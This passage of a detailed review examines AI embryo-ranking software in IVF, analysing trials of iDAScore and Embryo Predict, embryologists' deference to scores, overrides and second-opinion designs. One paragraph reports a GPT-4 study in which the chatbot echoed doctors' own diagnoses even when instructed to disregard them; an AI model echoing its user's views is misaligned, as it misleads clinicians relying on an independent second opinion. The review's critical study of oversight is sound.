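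The statistical evidence is also weak. A simple comparison of 161 with 139 out of 255 gives a p-value of about 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and this assumes that the panels are independent. Alife also compared the software with each embryologist separately, and with all of them on the panels where embryos had identical grades. With seven comparisons, the probability that at least one would fall below 0.05 by chance is about 30% if they are independent. According to the summary, Alife did not adjust the individual p-values for this, and readers cannot infer statistical significance from them.

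Over all 1,257 panels, the software's choices had led to about 17 more pregnancies than the average embryologist's. The software gained 22 in the panels where it contradicted a unanimous choice, so it must have lost about five in the 435 panels where the embryologists disagreed among themselves. These are the close decisions, where a second opinion ought to be most useful. The software did do better in the 72 panels where two or more embryos had identical grades (56.9% against 50.0%), but with so few panels the difference could easily be due to chance.

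*AI as Good as Embryologists at Embryo Selection for Transfer*, publicity from the clinic RSC of the SF Bay Area, describes what appears to be the same study and reports that the AI matched the embryologists' unanimous choice 99% of the time. This cannot be right for the data that the FDA reviewed. At that rate, the software could have disagreed with any one embryologist in at most about 443 panels (the 435 without a unanimous choice, plus 1% of the rest), but the FDA summary lists between 448 and 512 disagreements for each of the five. The clinic may have been describing an earlier version of the analysis, but only the FDA's 31% is consistent with the other published figures.

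The embryologists in ROVER never saw the AI scores, so the study cannot show how they would react to one. Their individual rates of disagreement with the software ranged from 36% to 41% of the panels. In Alife's clinical trial, where embryologists did see the scores, they passed over the top-scoring embryo for only 25 of 133 patients (19%). Deference to the software may explain some of that gap, but the patients and their embryos also differed between the two studies.

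### Experience and agreement with iDAScore

In a 2026 study, Berntsen and colleagues examined whether more experienced embryologists are more likely to agree with iDAScore. *Moving from subjectivity to standardization*, a commentary whose two authors declare no conflicts of interest, summarizes the main results. The study covered 1,321 cycles at one American fertility center between 2020 and 2023. Embryologists had used manual grading to choose a euploid embryo for the first transfer. In 58.6% of cycles, that embryo also had the highest iDAScore among the patient's euploid embryos.

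Vitrolife's *iDAScore & embryologist experience* (2026) found that more experienced embryologists agreed with the software more often. Agreement was about 51% for embryologists with up to three years' experience, 57% for those with three to five years and 63% for those with more. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, a fetal heartbeat was also more likely when the embryologist and the software agreed.

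Jørgen Berntsen, who works for Vitrolife, concludes that using iDAScore as an aid makes embryo evaluation more consistent and helps less experienced embryologists most. His study does not show this, because it looks back at choices embryologists made by manual grading. It measures how often iDAScore and manual grading agreed, not how embryologists choose when they see the score. His co-author Mark Larman is a Vitrolife executive.

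The pregnancy rate may be higher after agreement because those cases are easier. If a patient has one outstanding embryo, the embryologist and the software will probably both choose it, and it will probably do well. If all her embryos are mediocre, the two are more likely to disagree, and whichever embryo the doctor transfers is less likely to succeed. If this explanation is right, following the software in the harder cases might not improve anything. The study cannot show whether it is right, because in each disagreement the clinic transferred the embryologist's choice first, and the software's choice had no comparable chance.

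Agreement also fell as the number of usable embryos rose, which would happen even if both methods chose at random. Random choices would match half the time with two embryos and one time in eight with eight.

The evidence on whether experience improves embryo selection is mixed. In Kim's test, the seniors got about 36 of the 90 questions right without AI and the juniors 33.5, a small but statistically significant difference. Palmer found no significant difference between experience groups, and accuracy in the EMBRYOAID comparison was unrelated to the embryologists' experience, which ranged from 2 to 37 years. At the American center, pregnancy rates rose with the embryologist's experience, but according to the commentary, the study could control for human factors only to a limited extent.

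If experience makes so little difference to choosing embryos, it may also make little difference to catching a bad score. Seniors in Kim's study followed the AI less than juniors did, but their choices were no better. When both groups had the scores, juniors gave slightly more right answers (46.6 against 44.8), though the difference could be due to chance. A laboratory that relies on its most senior embryologist to catch the software's mistakes has no direct evidence that this works.

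### What embryologists say about AI

Surveys suggest that embryologists are interested in AI but not very confident using it. In a 2024 international survey summarized by Palmer and colleagues, 93.7% of embryologists were well informed about AI in the workplace. About 60% thought it should be part of routine laboratory work, and 73.3% were open to adopting it in the near future. Only 5.4% felt extremely confident about using it in their own role, and 45% had at least some ethical concerns.

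According to *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, a 2026 review, the share of IVF professionals who use AI rose from 24.8% in 2022 to 53.2% in a later count. These figures cover any kind of AI, so they do not show how many laboratories use embryo scores.

Embryologists' stated trust in an AI score is a poor guide to how they use it. After Kim's test, 62% of the embryologists said they had considered an embryo's appearance, the woman's age and the AI score, in that order, and 28% put the score ahead of age. Nobody seems to have put the score first. Yet the juniors had switched to the AI's choice in more than half of their disagreements with it. Age could not have helped much with the ranking, because every question used embryos from women in the same broad age group. An embryologist may sincerely believe that the score is a minor consideration and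 still follow it in many close cases.

### Why someone should test wrong scores

Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists deliberately wrong scores, but no published study appears to have done the same with embryologists. Kim and Palmer both showed people the real output of a system that was at least as good as they were. With such a system, an embryologist who checks each score carefully and one who accepts every score can both improve, so their average accuracy may not show whether they checked the scores.

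Kim's AI was wrong on 31 of the 90 questions, so the answers give some information about how embryologists handle its errors. Kim and colleagues do not report the most useful figure, which is how often embryologists who had the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one. Even that figure would be an imperfect test, because the software often fails on embryos that are also hard for people, and an embryologist who follows it on those may be making the same honest mistake.

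Researchers could measure how much a score influences embryologists by changing it at random. Suppose 100 embryologists see the same four blastocysts, but the screen gives the second embryo a score of 8.5 for half of them and 5.5 for the other half. If 60% of the first group choose that embryo and only 35% of the second group do, the score changed the decision for about 25% of people. Researchers wouldn't need to know which embryo would have led to a birth.

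To find out whether embryologists catch errors, researchers would also need cases where the score is plainly wrong. They could give the top score to a blastocyst with visible signs of degeneration, or to one whose video shows a cell splitting directly into three. An embryologist who looks properly should reject both. The second case would also show whether embryologists still watch the video when the score is high.

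If the experiment included too many absurd scores, participants would become suspicious and check more carefully than they do at work. Hiding a few errors among several hundred ordinary cases would be more realistic than the frequent errors in Dratsch's experiment, but getting a clear answer would take many more embryologists. Because the cases would be simulated, no patient would be at risk, and a clinic could run a small version with its own staff and old images before it starts using the software.

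## Trials in which AI chose the embryo and trials in which it advised

Tests on old images can show how a score changes an embryologist's choice, but only a trial with patients can show whether the score leads to more pregnancies. In some trials, the software's ranking determines which embryo the doctor transfers, while in others an embryologist chooses after seeing the software's advice. The main trial of each kind is a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. iDAScore failed its trial and Embryo Predict passed, but the two results are closer than they appear.

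### When the ranking decided

Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, randomized 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe between 2020 and 2022. All had at least two early blastocysts on day five, and none were using donated eggs or planning genetic testing. Vitrolife, which makes iDAScore, paid for the trial, and its employees helped design the trial and write the paper, but independent organizations collected and analyzed the data.

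For every patient, the embryologist first graded the blastocysts, chose one and recorded the choice. A computer then assigned the patient to a group. In the control group, the doctor transferred the embryologist's choice, and nobody ran iDAScore. In the AI group, the embryologist ran iDAScore and the doctor transferred the embryo with the highest score, even if the embryologist had chosen a different one.

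The published methods describe no way for staff to depart from the ranking. According to the trial's registry entry, ANZCTR's *Evaluation of the role of an artificial intelligence system* (2020), the AI step "will direct which embryo is transferred that morning". Neither the doctor nor the patient knew which group the patient was in until after the transfer, so the doctor could not knowingly have overruled the software. A British summary of the same trial, the Health Research Authority's *Evaluating iDA on day 5*, calls iDAScore a decision support tool, which may describe how clinics normally use it, but in this trial it chose the embryo.

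The embryologists also had little discretion, because they had to follow a scheme written for the trial that set which grades to prefer. The trial therefore compared an algorithm with a fixed rule applied to human grades. Illingworth and colleagues suggest that this standardization may have raised pregnancy rates above what the clinics usually achieve.

### The iDAScore result

In the AI group, 248 of 533 women (46.5%) had a clinical pregnancy, compared with 257 of 533 (48.2%) in the control group. The rate was 1.7 percentage points lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 7.7 points lower to 4.3 points higher). This did not show noninferiority, which required the whole interval to lie above a loss of 5 points. Excluding 64 women whose treatment broke the protocol hardly changed the result.

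The interval also includes zero, so the trial did not show that iDAScore was worse. The gap in live births was wider, at 39.8% with AI and 43.5% without, but that could be due to chance too (the interval runs from 9.9 points lower to 2.2 points higher).

Several accounts misreport the trial. In the headline of *iDAScore for embryo selection*, Vitrolife claims that the trial "confirms deep-learning AI effectiveness", though the trial did not meet its main goal. Dirican correctly reports that the trial did not show noninferiority, but adds that the AI group "was not inferior either", which the confidence interval does not support. In Medical Xpress (2024), the trial's researchers describe both the software and a human expert choosing an embryo for every patient, but in the control group only the embryologist chose.

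Dirican also reports the evaluation times as per embryo, but they are per patient. In a substudy of 38 patients, choosing an embryo took 21 seconds on average with iDAScore and 208 seconds by grading. At that rate, iDAScore would save about three minutes per patient, or about 50 hours over 1,000 cycles. The embryologists in the main trial did not save this time, because they also graded every patient's embryos.

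### A trial planned around a benefit

Illingworth and colleagues partly blame the failure on the control group's pregnancy rate, which was 48.2% rather than the 35.4% they had planned for. Differences are harder to measure precisely when rates are near 50%.

A bigger problem was that the researchers calculated how many patients they needed by assuming that iDAScore would raise the pregnancy rate by 5 points. If that had been right, the trial's 533 patients per group would have been enough, since the higher pregnancy rate would have increased the number needed only from 494 to about 525. But if iDAScore and the embryologists were equally good, a trial of this size would show noninferiority only about 37% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 4,200 patients.

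Illingworth and colleagues calculate that if iDAScore is truly 1.7 points worse, as the trial's best estimate suggests, it would take about 7,800 patients to show that the difference is within the 5-point margin, a number they call impractically large.

### Fresh and frozen transfers

The result differed between women who had a fresh embryo transferred and those who had all their embryos frozen first (freeze-all). In fresh transfers, 48.1% became pregnant with AI and 44.5% without. In freeze-all cycles, 49.5% became pregnant with AI and 61.3% without, a difference of almost 12 points.

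Illingworth and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The freeze-all patients had more day-five blastocysts (7.0 on average, against 4.2), which may have made a bad ranking more harmful. iDAScore may give higher scores to embryos that survive freezing and thawing less well. Or the difference may be due to chance. The paper describes the comparison as planned in one place and unplanned in another, and it was one of several subgroup comparisons, so a p-value of 0.032 is weak evidence.

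The control group's 61.3% is also surprisingly high. Freeze-all patients had produced more eggs, which usually goes with a better chance of pregnancy, but the AI group's pregnancy rate was hardly higher in freeze-all cycles than in fresh ones. Either selection by iDAScore lost most of the advantage these patients should have had, or the control patients were lucky. Earlier studies of past transfers found that iDAScore worked well on frozen embryos, which makes luck more plausible.

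### When the embryologist could override

Alife's trial of Embryo Predict, called LOTUS, enrolled 444 patients at seven American clinics. They were a promising group because each woman had to be using her own eggs and have at least eight collected, according to trials.co's *Evaluation of the Alife Hera System as an Adjunctive Tool* (2022), an early registry entry that uses the software's previous name. The entry also lists the trial as open-label, meaning that patients' group assignments were not concealed.

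The embryologist first graded the embryos and decided which were suitable for transfer. In the control group, the embryologist then chose by grade alone. According to the registry entry, the embryologist in the AI group would consider both the grade and the score. According to Alife's summary, published by the FDA, the embryologist used the score to choose, but the embryologist or the doctor could override it if they thought this necessary. In that account, the score was closer to a default, which people tend to leave alone.

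The main analysis covered 283 of the 444 patients. It included only those with at least two blastocysts or, if they had genetic testing, at least two euploid ones. The result therefore applies only to patients with a choice of embryos.

| | iDAScore trial | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided in the AI group | The software's ranking | The embryologist or doctor, after seeing the score |
| Patients in the main analysis | 1,066 | 283 |
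| Clinical pregnancy with AI | 46.5% | 72.9% (97 of 133) |
| Clinical pregnancy without AI | 48.2% | 68.0% (102 of 150) |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | −1.7 (−7.7 to 4.3) | +4.9 (−5.7 to 15.6) |
| Largest loss allowed | 5 points | 10 points |
| Noninferior | Not shown | Yes |

The trials reached different verdicts because their margins differed. iDAScore would have passed with LOTUS's 10-point margin, because its interval extends only to a loss of 7.7 points, and Embryo Predict would have failed with the iDAScore trial's 5-point margin, because its interval extends to a loss of 5.7 points. A 10-point margin is also generous. If a clinic's pregnancy rate fell from 68% to 60%, eight fewer women in every 100 would become pregnant from their first transfer, yet the new method would still count as noninferior in a large enough trial.

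*Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* describes the two trials as divergent and concludes that clinics should judge each product separately. That is sensible, but the trials don't show that one product is better than the other. The 6.6-point gap between their results (+4.9 and −1.7) could easily be due to chance in trials of this size, even before allowing for the different patients. The headline of a King's Global Affairs research summary, *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (2026), leaves out LOTUS, which met its goal. The summary's more careful claim, that AI tools in randomized trials have done no better than embryologists, is consistent with both results.

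According to the FDA summary, LOTUS did not show that Embryo Predict raises pregnancy rates. The trial's p-value of 0.003 is for the claim that the software is no more than 10 percentage points worse. The results by age are erratic, as expected with small groups. The AI group did better among women under 35 and over 37, but worse among those aged 35 to 37 (62.9% against 72.2%).

### The 25 overrides

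LOTUS is the only one of these trials with published figures on what happened when staff rejected the software's first choice. They did so for 25 of the 133 patients in the AI group. In 13 cases, the embryo they transferred scored at least 0.1 lower than the top one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 77% of these patients became pregnant. In the other 12, the scores were closer, and 75% became pregnant. Overall, 19 of the 25 patients (76%) became pregnant, compared with 78 of the 108 (72%) who received the software's first choice.

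The override group's small lead depends on a single patient, since one fewer pregnancy would have made its rate 72% as well. The 95% interval for 19 out of 25 runs from about 57% to 89%, so overriding could have been much better or much worse than the totals suggest.

The main problem is that the two groups contain different people, which adding more patients would not solve. Staff chose when to override, and they may have done so mostly for patients with several excellent embryos, where passing over the top score seemed safe. If the software's first choices for those 25 patients would have succeeded 84% of the time, the overrides led to about two fewer pregnancies, yet 76% would still look better than 72%. If staff instead overrode mostly in difficult cases, where every embryo had a flaw, 76% might be an excellent result.

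The FDA summary concludes that embryologists exercised judgment "without an apparent adverse impact on pregnancy outcomes". An adverse impact cannot be ruled out, because nobody knows what would have happened if those 25 patients had received the embryo that the software ranked first.

For some of the 108 patients who received the software's first choice, the embryologist would have picked the same embryo anyway, while for others the embryologist probably preferred another embryo and gave way. The summary does not separate these two groups, although the software changed the decision only in the second. In the iDAScore trial, where embryologists had to choose first, they and the software picked different embryos for 34% of patients. If the rate was the same in LOTUS, staff disagreed with the software in about 45 cases, overriding it in 25 and giving way in about 20. This is only a guess, since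 the two trials used different software and had different patients.

Neither trial tested whether the power to override helps, because nobody in the iDAScore trial's AI group had that power, while staff in LOTUS had it for every patient in the AI group. To isolate its effect, a trial would have to assign some patients to the software's first choice without exception and others to the same software with an embryologist who can overrule it. Comparing the two existing trials can't isolate the effect because they also differ in software, patients and countries.

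### Earlier trials

Illingworth and colleagues summarize earlier trials of two systems older than iDAScore. Kieslinger and colleagues (2023) tested Eeva, the first system the FDA permitted, alongside normal grading on day three. The ongoing pregnancy rate was no different from that with grading alone. The researchers had registered the trial in 2015, and by the time they published it, most clinics had switched to transferring blastocysts.

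Ahlström and colleagues (2022) tested KIDScore, Vitrolife's older model, and also found no difference in ongoing pregnancy. The software saved little time, because an embryologist still had to record the features by hand.

*Obstetric and perinatal outcomes*, a follow-up of the Eeva trial, adds that recent randomized trials of time-lapse monitoring have found no increase in total live births and no shorter time to pregnancy within a year. Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* reports a similar result from a 2024 trial of nearly 1,600 participants in the UK and Hong Kong, in which the live birth rate was 33.7% with time-lapse imaging and 33% without. These trials do not settle whether newer software makes better use of the videos, but a clinic that buys time-lapse incubators to run iDAScore cannot count on the incubators alone to raise its birth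 rate.

No other randomized trial of AI embryo ranking appears to have reported pregnancy results in 2026. The closest is *Embryo selection by non-invasive preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy*, which tested a genetic method that does not use AI. The ongoing pregnancy rate after the first transfer was 38.7% with the genetic test and 36.8% with grading alone. Even with 1,152 women, the confidence interval for the difference ranged from 3.7 percentage points worse with the genetic test to 7.5 points better.

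### Why a difference is hard to find

A trial compares all the patients in each group, but the choice of method affects only those for whom the methods select different embryos. In the AI group of the iDAScore trial, the software and the embryologist picked the same embryo for 344 of 523 patients (65.8%), so these women would have had the same embryo transferred in either group.

The overall figures therefore understate how much a disagreement could matter. If a loss of 1.7 points across all patients came entirely from the 34% with different choices, the loss among them would be about 5 points. By the same calculation, the trial's 5-point margin would have allowed a loss of almost 15 points in the cases where the software changed the choice.

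This dilution also makes benefits harder to detect. If the software's choice raised the pregnancy rate by 10 percentage points whenever it differed from the embryologist's, the rate across all patients would rise by only about 3.4 points. A trial would need nearly 7,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

Researchers could reduce the number of patients needed by running both methods on everyone and randomizing only the patients for whom the two methods select different embryos. If this happened as often as in the iDAScore trial, a trial equivalent to the one with 7,800 patients would need to screen about 2,700 patients and randomize about 900 of them.

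The same approach could test overrides. Whenever an embryologist wanted to reject the software's first choice, a computer would randomly decide whether the doctor transferred the software's choice or the embryologist's first. The other embryo would stay frozen for later. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two would take almost 700 attempted overrides, or about 3,600 patients if staff overrode the software as often as in LOTUS.

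Companies also update their software faster than researchers can run trials. The iDAScore trial used version 1 throughout, and Vitrolife's researchers had described version 2 before the results came out. Illingworth and colleagues suggest that later versions may need other methods of evaluation. The iDAScore trial is a reason to be wary of the obvious alternative, studying past transfers. Its planners expected a gain of 5 points, and Medical Xpress reports that the team's earlier studies of past decisions had suggested the software might do better than a human expert.

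### What a better order can change

Dirican argues that re-ordering frozen embryos cannot change a patient's total chance of a birth, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a woman has three frozen embryos whose chances of leading to a birth are 60%, 50% and 30%. If she has them transferred one at a time until one succeeds, the chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 14%, so her total chance of a birth is 86% in any order.

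The order of the embryo transfers affects how long treatment takes. The patient will need 1.6 transfers on average if the doctor transfers the best embryo first, and about 2.05 in the reverse order. If she stops after two failed transfers, the order also changes her total chance of success, which is 80% with the best embryos first and 65% with the worst first.

A competent embryologist might mistakenly swap the top two embryos, but would not reverse the whole order. Swapping the top two raises the average number of transfers from 1.6 to 1.7 and does not change the woman's chance of a birth, even if she stops after two. Most disagreements between an embryologist and the software are probably closer to this case, although the mistake matters more for a woman who can afford only one transfer.

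Both the iDAScore trial and LOTUS measured pregnancy from a single transfer, where the order in which embryos are used matters most. Illingworth and colleagues did not report total births per patient, but they expect them to be similar in both groups because nobody rejected an embryo for a low score. The score could only add embryos. In the AI group, laboratories also froze blastocysts that failed their usual criteria if the cavity filled the embryo and the score was at least 5. The AI group had 4.8 frozen embryos on average, and the control group had 4.1. The AI group also started with slightly more blastocysts, so the rule may explain only part of the gap. Keeping extra embryos, unlike re-ordering them, can raise the total chance of a birth even for a patient who uses them all.

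According to TrialX's *Evaluation of a Fully Automated AI Tool for Embryo Ranking*, the university hospital UZ Brussel is randomly assigning freeze-all patients to have their embryos ranked either by an embryologist or by iDAScore alone. The embryologist follows a set order of priorities, starting with the day of freezing, and uses the time-lapse video to break ties. Doctors then transfer the embryos one by one in the assigned order, and the researchers count the transfers needed to achieve a clinical pregnancy, for up to a year after egg collection. Clinical Trials Finder lists the trial under the same title, with 1,325 participants and a start date of 11 December 2025.

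Because every patient has all her embryos frozen, the trial will also show whether iDAScore's poor freeze-all result was due to chance. In the AI group, the score alone determines the order in which embryos are transferred, so the trial will not show whether an embryologist's veto is useful.

Syfrah lists another trial, which began in April 2026 and whose main outcome is live birth after the first transfer. Its AI score uses DNA that embryos release into the fluid around them. The trial aims to enroll 520 participants, so it is likely to detect a difference only if it is about 12 percentage points or more, far larger than any found in earlier trials of embryo-ranking software.

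## Independence, disagreement and override in the design of the review

Doctors ask for second opinions because another competent person may notice what they missed. A second opinion is most useful when the person giving it judges the case independently, is about as skilled as the first, and can explain their reasoning if the two disagree. Embryo-ranking software has so far been about as accurate as embryologists, but it tends to make the same mistakes and usually gives no reasons.

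### How independent the software is

Embryo Predict and iDAScore do not take the embryologist's grade as an input, so the grade cannot sway the score. Chatbots are more easily influenced. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses with them. In a sample of 58 cases, the chatbot's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered without seeing them, and 48% of the time when they came with the case, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. An embryologist who tells a chatbot which embryo they prefer and then asks for its view may get their own opinion back.

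Two assessors who never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes. This happened with the 1,681 pairs of blastocysts in *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection*. The average embryologist and the AI model disagreed on only 17.5% of the pairs, and 73% of their shared choices were right. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 43% of the pairs, and 83% of their shared choices would have been right.

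An embryologist who learns that the model agrees should become only slightly more confident, going from 68% (the average accuracy without AI) to 73%. Disagreement is more informative, because the embryologist was right in only 43% of the pairs where the two chose differently. The embryologists had not seen the model's choices, so copying cannot explain the overlap between their choices and the model's. In some pairs, the better-looking embryo probably failed for a reason that images could not show.

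### Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, consider whether AI could replace the doctor who gives a second opinion on a diagnosis. In their account, two doctors who assess the same evidence are peers, and their views deserve equal weight. If the second doctor disagrees, the doctor in charge should become less confident and needs to justify whichever diagnosis they settle on. The two can work toward that justification by exchanging reasons. One may persuade the other, or both may decide they need more tests.

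A doctor cannot ask the software why it reached its answer or change that answer by arguing with it. The doctor must therefore either accept a recommendation they cannot confirm or reject it without being able to say what is wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel doubt that methods for explaining AI output will solve this, because doctors rely on their own assumptions to interpret the features these methods highlight.

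The main counterargument is that a record of accuracy is enough for doctors to trust software, just as they prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. Kempt and Nagel accept that a good record is a reason to expect accurate advice in general. They reply that relying on it in a particular dispute ends the dispute without establishing whether the doctor or the software was wrong about the case.

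They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement". The doctor may go ahead if the AI's diagnosis matches their own, but another doctor must give an opinion if the AI contradicts it. They compare the software to a trusted colleague who gives a different diagnosis and dies before discussing it. The first doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

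### Whether agreement needs checking too

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement also needs a justification. Two assessors can reach the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, and a doctor cannot tell whether this has happened if the software gives no reasons. They argue that the rule should then require another doctor in every case, which would make diagnosis slower than it was without AI, and they see this as a reason to doubt the rule. They suggest making AI systems easier to interpret and training doctors to watch for falling accuracy and poor data.

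The figures from the 1,681 pairs partly support both sides. Kempt and Nagel are right that disagreement is the stronger warning. But the average embryologist made 543 mistakes, and the model made the same mistake in 376 of them (69%). A laboratory that reviewed only the cases where the two disagreed would not review any of those 376. Reviewing every case might not help much either, because a second embryologist would see the same misleading pictures.

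The time a second review takes is less of a problem for embryo ranking than one would expect from Jongsma and Sand's argument. In the iDAScore trial, disagreement occurred for 34% of patients, and choosing an embryo by grading took 208 seconds. At those rates, a second embryologist would need about 20 hours per 1,000 patients to review only the disagreements, or 58 hours to review every patient. A clinic could manage either, although a small laboratory may not always have a second embryologist available.

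The more serious difficulty is that the second embryologist may share the first one's blind spots. In ROVER, Alife's study with simulated patients, the software contradicted all five embryologists in 255 panels. In those panels, a second opinion from any colleague would have confirmed the first embryologist's choice and increased their confidence in what was, on average, the worse option.

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue that a second doctor can complicate a dispute. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers close monitoring. Finding another doctor could delay urgent treatment, and that doctor might recommend a third option. Pozzi and colleagues also reject always deferring to the software,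 and they criticize guidelines that let doctors overrule it but give no criteria for when they should. They want doctors to treat a disagreement as information. In this case, it might lead the doctor to choose a short course of blood thinners as a compromise.

An embryologist can't compromise between two embryos, but usually has time to look again, especially if the embryos are frozen. They could rewatch the video for abnormal divisions, check the picture for debris and make sure the software analyzed the right embryo. They might still disagree with the score, but they would have tested their own choice.

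### When overriding pays

Final authority affects the result only when the human and the software choose differently. Let q be the share of cases in which they do, and r the share of those disagreements in which the human overrides the software. Let h be the success rate of the human's picks where the human prevails, and a the success rate of the software's picks where the software prevails. As a share of all cases, the successes that come from disagreements are:

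q × [r × h + (1 − r) × a]

In the ROVER panels where all five embryologists agreed, the software chose a different embryo 31% of the time. In those cases, the embryologists' choices had succeeded 54.5% of the time and the software's 63.1%. If the same figures held for 1,000 real patients, there would be 310 disagreements. The table shows how many of those 310 patients would become pregnant under different patterns of overriding.

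| Pattern of overriding | r | h | a | Pregnancies among the 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | – | 63.1% | 196 |
| Always | 100% | 54.5% | – | 169 |
| At random | 20% | 54.5% | 63.1% | 190 |
| When the software's pick is weak | 20% | 75% | 66.4% | 211 |
| When both picks are strong | 20% | 75% | 58.9% | 193 |

Indiscriminate overriding loses pregnancies because it replaces the software's picks with picks that are worse on average. The last two rows use invented success rates to illustrate selective overriding. In both, staff override the software for 62 patients, 75% of whom become pregnant. In the first of these rows, the software's picks for those patients would have succeeded 50% of the time, so overriding adds about 15 pregnancies. In the other, they would have succeeded 80% of the time, so overriding loses about three.

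Call the success rate of the rejected picks a′, and let A be the success rate the software's picks would have across all the disagreements, which is 63.1% here. The formula then becomes:

q × [A + r × (h − a′)]

Overriding improves results only if h is greater than a′, so staff must be able to recognize cases in which their own pick is better. A clinic can measure h, which was 76% in LOTUS, but it cannot observe a′ directly because it did not transfer the rejected embryos at the time.

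Some embryologists may have more reason to override than others. According to the FDA summary, one of ROVER's five embryologists did better than the software in the panels where the two disagreed (59.6% against 56.7%). The other four did worse, by 1.9 to 8.4 percentage points. If the first embryologist's lead was real, always overriding the software would have gained 13 pregnancies over the 1,257 panels. But a lead of that size could easily be due to chance, and most embryologists have no comparable record of their own performance.

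An override is more likely to improve the choice when the embryologist has information that the software lacks. Embryo Predict analyzes one picture, whereas the embryologist may have seen an abnormal division on video or noticed that an embryo survived thawing badly. An embryologist who prefers another embryo based only on how it looks in the same picture has less reason to expect to be right.

### Who should look first

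Research on human-AI teams mostly asks whether the team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) criticizes this research for ignoring how large the gain is and what resources the interaction requires. A clinic deciding when to show the score needs to know both.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice is one form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques meant to make people think before they rely on a machine. It is meant to keep doctors from looking at the software's answer first and then fitting their own diagnosis to it, a problem that Kempt and Nagel (2021) anticipate in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*.

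Three experiments compared this order with showing the advice first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. In Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but set it to be right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. The third experiment was Everett's trial with written cases. The table shows average final accuracy for the first two experiments and the average score for Everett's trial.

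| Experiment | AI's answer first | Person's answer first | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, all findings | 91% | 90% | About 190 seconds either way |
| Fogliato and colleagues, clearer findings that the AI got wrong | 62% | 66% | – |
| Schlicker and colleagues, AI always wrong | 64.6% | 52.1% | Not reported |
| Everett and colleagues | 85% | 82% | 631 seconds (AI first), 688 seconds (person first) |

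None of these experiments showed that answering first improves final decisions overall. The radiologists who answered first followed wrong advice slightly less often, but they also ignored a lot of correct advice. They changed only 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's, even though the AI was more accurate than they were (94%).

The radiologists who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged. They wanted one 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI's answers from the start. These rates are imprecise because the study was small. Still, a laboratory that asks embryologists to choose before seeing the AI's answer should probably not let them decide when a disagreement needs another opinion.

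Schlicker's participants had the opposite problem of giving up right answers. In the group that answered first, unaided accuracy stayed roughly the same throughout, but participants often switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's advice. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time, and the researchers paired each sound with a display from a different recording as a further clue. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterward that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI.

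Experience may explain the difference between the two experiments. Fogliato's radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, while more than a third of Schlicker's participants were still students. Being told that the AI was 96% accurate may also have made Schlicker's participants doubt themselves. An embryologist who has heard that the software outperforms people could react the same way.

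Everett's doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone and higher with the AI, whether they saw its answer before or after giving their own. Those who saw its answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that would most affect a patient. Among those who answered first, the score on these parts rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The difference in time between the two groups widened to 92 seconds and became statistically significant only when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

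Other forms of cognitive forcing show the AI's answer only on request or make people wait for it. Fogliato and colleagues report that in earlier research these methods improved decisions and reduced reliance on the AI, but took more time. Much of that research used members of the public, who may respond differently from specialists.

Asking embryologists to choose before they see the score is still useful, because otherwise nobody can tell what they would have chosen without it or whether it changed their minds. Schlicker and colleagues add that regular unaided practice may help doctors keep their skills. Since US labels already require embryologists to assess embryos before using the score, recording a first choice should take little extra time.

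### A second human for disagreements

Breast screening provides the largest tests of something like Kempt and Nagel's rule. In the UK, two people normally read each mammogram, and if they disagree, one or more further readers arbitrate. If AI replaces one of the first two readers, a human reviews any disagreement between the AI and the remaining reader.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used past readings to calculate how this would change the workload. The number of ordinary human readings fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, but arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time fell by 32.1%. The published totals imply that the researchers counted one arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, so disagreements offset a sizable part of the savings. The cancer detection rate rose by 17.7% or 20.2%,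 depending on which cases the sites sent to arbitration.

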